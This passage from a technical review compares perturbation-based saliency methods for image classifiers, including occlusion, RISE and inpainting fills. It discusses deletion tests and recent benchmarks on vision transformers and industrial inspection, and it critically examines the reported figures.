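LILI took almost three times as long as LIME, or about 8 milliseconds extra per copy. At that rate, RISE's 8,000 copies would take about a minute longer. But RISE may not suit inpainting. Its masks leave visible pieces all over the photo, which would often give an inpainter enough clues to repaint the object. A single large occlusion square leaves fewer clues. Lindl and colleagues tested neither RISE nor occlusion.

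### Removing seals from the ice

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used inpainting to test whole objects rather than to make a map. Their detector finds harbour seals in drone photos of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined each detected seal with a segmentation model, had the image generator Stable Diffusion fill the outline with plausible ice or water, and ran the detector again.

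The detections disappeared in 36 of 44 photos. When the researchers kept the seals and replaced the background, the detector missed them in only 42 of 660 composites, or 6.4%, but it missed them in 32% of those with beach backgrounds. These results are good evidence that the detector relies mainly on the seals and not on the ice around them. They don't show which part of a seal matters, because each edit removes or keeps the whole animal.

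The paper reports an average confidence of 0.108 for the eight photos in which detections persisted. This can't be right, because only detections with a confidence of at least 0.40 counted. The figure makes sense as an average over all 44 photos, with zero for the 36 without detections. That would put the average for the other eight at about 0.59, so the detector was still fairly confident in those photos. We can't tell whether it was responding to the scenery, another seal or something that Stable Diffusion had painted.

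Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector labelled half of those as seals. In one case, two edits looked much the same, but one produced no detection and the other produced a detection with a confidence of 0.45, just above the threshold. A small change in the painted pixels could have made the difference.

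Stable Diffusion is also much slower than LaMa. Removing seals took about 3 seconds per photo with rectangular masks and 4.5 seconds with precise outlines. At 3 seconds each, the 8,000 copies for one RISE map would take almost seven hours if made one after another. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend the technique for validation and investigating failures, not for routine use. They also tried LaMa, but it often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills in their photos.

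### Explaining two models at once

The main objection to inpainting is that the resulting map reflects both the classifier and the inpainter. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout. If a mask covers the snout, the inpainter will most likely fill in another snout, so the score stays high and the snout looks unimportant.

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 with a snout and 0.5 without one, and the inpainter paints a snout nine times out of ten. The average drop is 0.04 instead of 0.4. An inpainter trained on different photos might paint fewer snouts and produce a different map for the same classifier. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also warn that diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, carry "implicit priors", or assumptions learned from their training data.

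Every choice of fill involves an assumption. Using grey assumes that grey means "nothing here", and blurring assumes that the fine detail is what matters. An inpainter's assumptions are harder to describe, but they are closer to what real photos look like, and users can look at some of the painted images and reject any where the inpainter has put the hidden snout back.

This reply is right but incomplete, because a plausible fill also changes what is being measured. Covering a region with a grey square measures how much the score depends on the region's pixels, plus the effect of the square. Filling it with an inpainter measures how much the region adds to what the rest of the photo already suggests. The snout gets 0.4 on the first measure and 0.04 on the second. Someone checking whether a detector uses the seal or the ice needs an edit that removes the seal, so an inpainter that paints likely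 content is useful only if it paints ice.

The choice of fill is particularly difficult in medicine. In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn that black or solid-colour patches on a tissue slide create artefacts that look nothing like tissue and distort the map. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared several fills on medical images, including an average of healthy training images. Its removal test results depended on the fill, and it found no clear criterion for choosing one.

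Filling with healthy tissue at least tests something a doctor might want to know, which is whether the score would fall if the area were healthy. For other images, it is safer to make the map with two very different fills, such as the mean colour and an inpainted background, although this doubles the number of evaluations. If a region matters with the mean colour but not with inpainting, the flat patch itself may have changed the score, or the inpainter may have painted the object back. Looking at a few of the inpainted copies will often show which.

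## A 2026 comparison on eight image classifiers

Most of the results so far come from VGG16 or ResNet50, which are more than ten years old. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested occlusion, RISE and 11 other explanation methods on ResNet50 and seven vision transformers. It used 1,000 photos from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects, and explained the class each network predicted. Occlusion and RISE worked on all eight networks, while two methods that use a transformer's attention values worked on only one.

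### Finding the object

These are the pointing game scores for occlusion, RISE and Grad-CAM:

| Network | Occlusion | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

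The scores make the methods look better than they are, because the boxes around the objects cover 59% of the photo on average and even a random point scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, occlusion gets 87% of the way from 0.61 to a perfect score, and RISE gets 54%. On ViT-B/16, occlusion gets only 38% of the way and RISE 31%.

Occlusion beat RISE on seven of the eight networks, even though the scoring may have put occlusion at a disadvantage. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a region that lowers the class score counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. The highest point of an occlusion map may therefore lie on evidence against the class. RISE maps are unaffected because their values can't be negative.

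Grad-CAM scored best on six networks but scored below the random baseline on EfficientViT-B2. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention, and Nishankar and colleagues found that its last feature map is much flatter than Swin's. Occlusion and RISE may have kept working because they use only the network's output, whereas Grad-CAM relies on that feature map.

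The scores for the last five networks in the table may come from far fewer than 1,000 photos. These networks have 55 pointing game scores, one per network for each of 11 methods, and 53 have an even second decimal, such as 0.78 or 0.92. About half would be odd with 1,000 photos, but all would be even with 50, because each hit would add 0.02. The paper says that every network had the same 1,000 photos and doesn't explain the pattern. If the true number was 50, a score of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences in these rows mean little. The gap between occlusion and Grad-CAM on EfficientViT would still be too large to attribute to chance.

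### Stable maps that are nearly flat

To measure stability, Nishankar and colleagues altered each photo slightly three times and recorded the largest change in the map, so lower scores are better. RISE had the best mean rank, 2.50, among the 11 methods that ran on every network. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.327 and occlusion scored 0.938. However, eight networks were too few for the statistical test to distinguish RISE from any method except LIME and GradientSHAP.

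Nishankar and colleagues point out that a map can be stable because it contains very little. Their example is Attention Rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention values through its layers and produced stable but nearly flat maps. They also measured how concentrated each map is with a version of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all pixels have the same value and approaches 1 if a few pixels hold nearly everything. On ViT-B/16, Attention Rollout scored 0.126 and RISE only 0.023. RISE stayed below 0.04 on every network, while occlusion ranged from 0.37 to 0.51.

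Much of RISE's flatness probably comes from the constant offset in its formula. In the first dog example, the four regions have RISE values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two values, divided by twice their mean:

$$\frac{0.1}{2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.06.$$

Subtracting 0.7 from every value leaves 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. This raises the coefficient to 0.5, although the pattern in the map does not change.

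Nishankar and colleagues write that they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which should have removed the offset. A rescaled map can have a coefficient as low as 0.03 only if almost all of its pixels have nearly the same value, which is unlikely for a smooth RISE map. The published figures look more like those of raw maps. If so, they are weak evidence of how well RISE separates an object from its background.

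The stability test doesn't show how much RISE maps vary between runs either. Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, 0. If their software reset the seed before each map, RISE used the same masks on the original and altered photos, so most of the sampling noise cancelled out.

### Where the 11 seconds come from

The benchmark gives these average times per map on one graphics processor (GPU):

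| Method | Time per map |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.021 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.027 s |
| Plain gradient | 0.032 s |
| RISE | 0.67 s |
| LIME | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion | 11.0 s |

Occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE in this comparison, whereas in the 2018 comparison on ResNet50, RISE needed 18 times as many evaluations as occlusion. The 2026 paper doesn't report occlusion's window size and stride or the number of RISE masks, which largely determine the running times.

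A small stride could explain the reversal. If each evaluation takes 1 millisecond, 11.0 seconds is enough for about 11,000 evaluations, which is close to the 11,025 positions of a 16-pixel square with a stride of 2. At the same speed, 0.67 seconds is enough for 670 masks.

The software could also account for the difference in time, because a GPU can process many images together much faster than one by one. Suppose the software ran the occluded copies singly at 10 milliseconds each, which is plausible given that Grad-CAM's forward and backward pass took 27 milliseconds. The 11.0 seconds would then cover only 1,100 positions, about as many as a 32-pixel square has with a stride of 6. If RISE's copies ran in batches at 0.3 milliseconds each, it could have used about 2,200 masks. Given these two times, occlusion could have used 16 times as many evaluations as RISE, or half as many.

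The comparison probably ran RISE with fewer than the 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50. Running 8,000 masks in 0.67 seconds would require about 12,000 evaluations per second, averaged over networks with up to 88 million parameters, which is very fast for one GPU. Using fewer masks makes the maps noisier, which may have lowered RISE's score in the pointing game.

The shortest times also don't reliably reflect the amount of computation. SmoothGrad was faster than a single plain gradient, even though it averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the photo. Differences of a few milliseconds probably come from the software.

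Running times from different papers are even harder to compare. Stefani and colleagues write that hiding pixels one at a time can take several hours per image, but at 10 milliseconds per evaluation, a 224-by-224-pixel image would take about eight minutes.

### Does cost buy fidelity?

Nishankar and colleagues title their chart of cost and quality "Cost buys no fidelity". However, the chart's measure of quality is the average pointing game score, which doesn't measure faithfulness.

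The comparison did include two measures of faithfulness. One of them, Faithfulness Correlation, involves hiding 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per photo, and calculating the correlation between how far the score falls and how high those pixels' values are in the map. A test found no significant difference between the methods on this measure (p = 0.57).

The measure was unlikely to work with these settings. Even if a map had nothing to do with the classifier, correlations based on 20 points would vary by chance with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, which is close to the benchmark's median standard deviation between photos, 0.234. Hiding 224 of 50,176 pixels removes less than half a percent of the photo, so the score probably hardly changed.

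These correlations also support the suspicion about the number of photos. If the averages were only noise, they would typically differ from zero by about 0.007 with 1,000 photos and about 0.033 with 50. For the five networks with the even scores, the typical difference is about 0.036, close to the figure for 50 photos.

The other measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time and checks whether the batches that the map ranks higher cause larger drops in the score. It came closer to separating the methods, with p = 0.011, or 0.055 after a correction for testing five measures. Averaging the published scores over the eight networks gives:

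| Method | Pointing game | Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.057 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.87 | −0.039 |
| LIME | 0.87 | −0.066 |
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.079 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.137 |

Higher is better in both columns, and the order of the methods almost reverses from one to the other. RISE had the best Faithfulness Estimate of all methods on three networks, and its average is nearly twice Grad-CAM's. The benchmark therefore found some gain in fidelity from a slower method, although the evidence is only suggestive given the p-value and the variation between networks. The results don't show that such a gain requires a slow method, because the plain gradient has the highest average and takes 0.03 seconds.

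A third test might have been a fairer measure of how well the maps locate the object, but Nishankar and colleagues didn't run it on occlusion, RISE or LIME because of the computation required. They calculated the share of each map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18. On three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing game score, its share was 0.51 to 0.60, so almost half of each map's total value was outside the object. RISE's offset would have to be removed before running this test, because it pulls the share towards 0.18 whatever the map's pattern.

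Whether a slower method is worth using also depends on access to the network's weights. If they are available, SmoothGrad is a good choice for finding objects, even on EfficientViT, where it scored 0.92 on both versions. For a private model, the options in this benchmark are occlusion, RISE and LIME. LIME pointed at the object most often, but it had the lowest Faithfulness Estimate of the three and the least stable maps. It is hard to predict from the ResNet-50 results alone which method will work best on another network, since the average correlation between the rankings on two networks was only 0.35.

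### RISE as a control

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, uses RISE to examine whether some networks are harder to explain than others, or whether the usual explanation methods suit some networks better. Its main tests use wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc have failed. The explanation method was Grad-CAM for three networks and Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

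The deletion scores differed widely. RISE was a useful control because it treats every network in the same way. If the differences remained with RISE, they would probably come from the networks. The researchers used 4,000 masks, an 8 by 8 grid and a keep probability of 0.5. They also repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a collection of product photos, with networks that label each product as good or defective. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

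| Network | Wafers, internal method | Wafers, RISE | Products, internal method | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention blocks | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On wafers, RISE almost removed the differences between networks and beat the internal method every time. This is good evidence that the explanation methods caused most of the original gap. Removing pixels in random order gave scores of 0.475 to 0.508, so Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet18 and DenseNet121 were no better than chance, and nobody could have known this from the heatmaps alone.

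The extra computation clearly gave better results here. A RISE map took 4,000 evaluations, compared with one forward pass for Attention Rollout. The paper recommends RISE as a reference for offline checks, and faster methods for everyday use.

The results on the product photos were nearly the opposite. Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks it was applied to, and the differences between networks remained. The paper suggests that these networks, pretrained on ImageNet, may have learned very different features. It also notes that nobody tuned the number of masks, the keep probability or the fill for this task.

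The fill may be a large part of the problem. DenseNet121's score of 0.938 is an average over the whole deletion process, so the probability of "defective" can't have been below 0.5 for more than about an eighth of the process. The network kept classifying products as defective even when most of the photo was blank, which makes some sense because a product with pieces missing does look defective. RISE makes its maps from photos with pieces missing, so if nearly all of them score high, the map will be mostly noise. But this can't be the whole explanation, since deleting in Grad-CAM's order did lower ResNet18's score.

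RISE did better on other measures. Its maps overlapped the marked defects better than Grad-CAM's on all three networks, although the overlap was small for both methods. On ResNet18, for example, the overlap was 0.165 for RISE and 0.133 for Grad-CAM, where 1 is a perfect match.

### When the map and the test use the same masks

RISE may have done well on wafers partly because the deletion test sets pixels to zero, just as RISE's masks do. The audit's insertion test may favor RISE for the same reason, since it starts from an image of zeros.

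Occlusion's advantage is guaranteed in the simplest case, where the test hides one square, with the same size and fill that occlusion used, and records the score. Occlusion's top square is the one that caused the largest drop, so no other method can do better.

This remains true if the fill caused the drop. For example, a classifier might give a photo of a dog under a clear sky a score of 0.9 for "dog". Covering the dog's face with a grey square lowers the score to 0.5, but covering a piece of sky lowers it to 0.4, because the classifier mistakes the square for a kite. Occlusion therefore ranks the sky first. The deletion test covers the same piece of sky and also gets 0.4, so this map gets a better result than one that correctly ranked the face first.

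Real deletion tests remove hundreds of small batches of pixels, so the advantage is less certain. Occlusion came last in the 2018 comparison despite its similarity to the test, and RISE did badly on the product photos. For wafers, the background is normally zero, so setting a failed chip to zero produces a fairly ordinary image, and RISE's large lead there is less likely to come only from a shared artefact. But in the audit, a blurred fill was tried only on the internal methods, where it changed the ranking, and not on RISE.

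In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) raised the more basic problem of whether such tests give consistent answers. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photos only 32 pixels wide, and made maps with four white-box methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. They then removed pixels from most to least important, and in the reverse order, replacing them with either the mean colour or random colours.

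They borrowed their main check from psychological testing, where several people rate the same thing. Here each photo acts as a rater that ranks the explanation methods. The agreement between photos is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between their rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If every photo gives the same ranking, $\alpha$ is 1, and if the rankings are random, it is about 0.

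Tomsett and colleagues found that these measures can be unreliable for individual maps, depend on implementation details, and don't all measure the same thing. A good deletion score for one photo is therefore weak evidence that its map is right. They tested neither occlusion nor RISE, so their results don't show that deletion favours masking methods.

Brunke and colleagues, in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, object that random colours change with every run, which could itself make the results less consistent. They add that Tomsett and colleagues analysed only 100 steps, which at one pixel per step covers about 10% of a CIFAR-10 photo. Their own tests used fixed fills and removed every pixel, and the scores still depended on the fill.

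### Retraining the network

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with the unfamiliar look of masked photos by training a new network on them:

1. Make a map for every training photo.
2. Replace the pixels that the maps rank highest.
3. Train a new network with the same design on the altered photos.
4. Measure how much accuracy it loses compared with the original.

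A large drop in accuracy suggests that the maps found important pixels. The new network was trained on masked photos, so the fill resembles its training data. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments because it needs a lot of computation and can only be used to evaluate a method as a whole, not a single map.

ROAR takes especially long with masking methods. At the benchmark's speeds, making maps for ImageNet's 1.3 million training photos would take one GPU about 10 days with RISE and 165 days with occlusion, before any retraining. ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. If either a dog's head or its body alone is enough to identify it, removing every head may barely reduce the new network's accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on heads.

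ROAD (Remove and Debias), a later alternative by Rong and colleagues, avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the outline of the removed area is harder to see. This makes the edited photo less strange, but a deletion test with this fill still measures the classifier's response to one kind of edit.

The 2026 papers offer no agreed replacement for the deletion test. Nishankar and colleagues recommend more realistic fills and tests with known correct answers. The industrial audit keeps the deletion test but treats each score as specific to one combination of network, explanation method and fill. It recommends comparing every map with a random ranking and with RISE, and repeating the test with another fill.

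Researchers could measure how much RISE benefits from a matching fill by making one set of RISE maps with the mean colour and another with a blurred copy of the photo, then running the deletion test on both sets with both fills. If each set does best with its own fill, the difference shows how much of the score comes from the match. For 1,000 photos with 4,000 masks per map, making the maps would take 8 million evaluations, about as many as running RISE on 1,000 photos at its usual setting for ResNet50.
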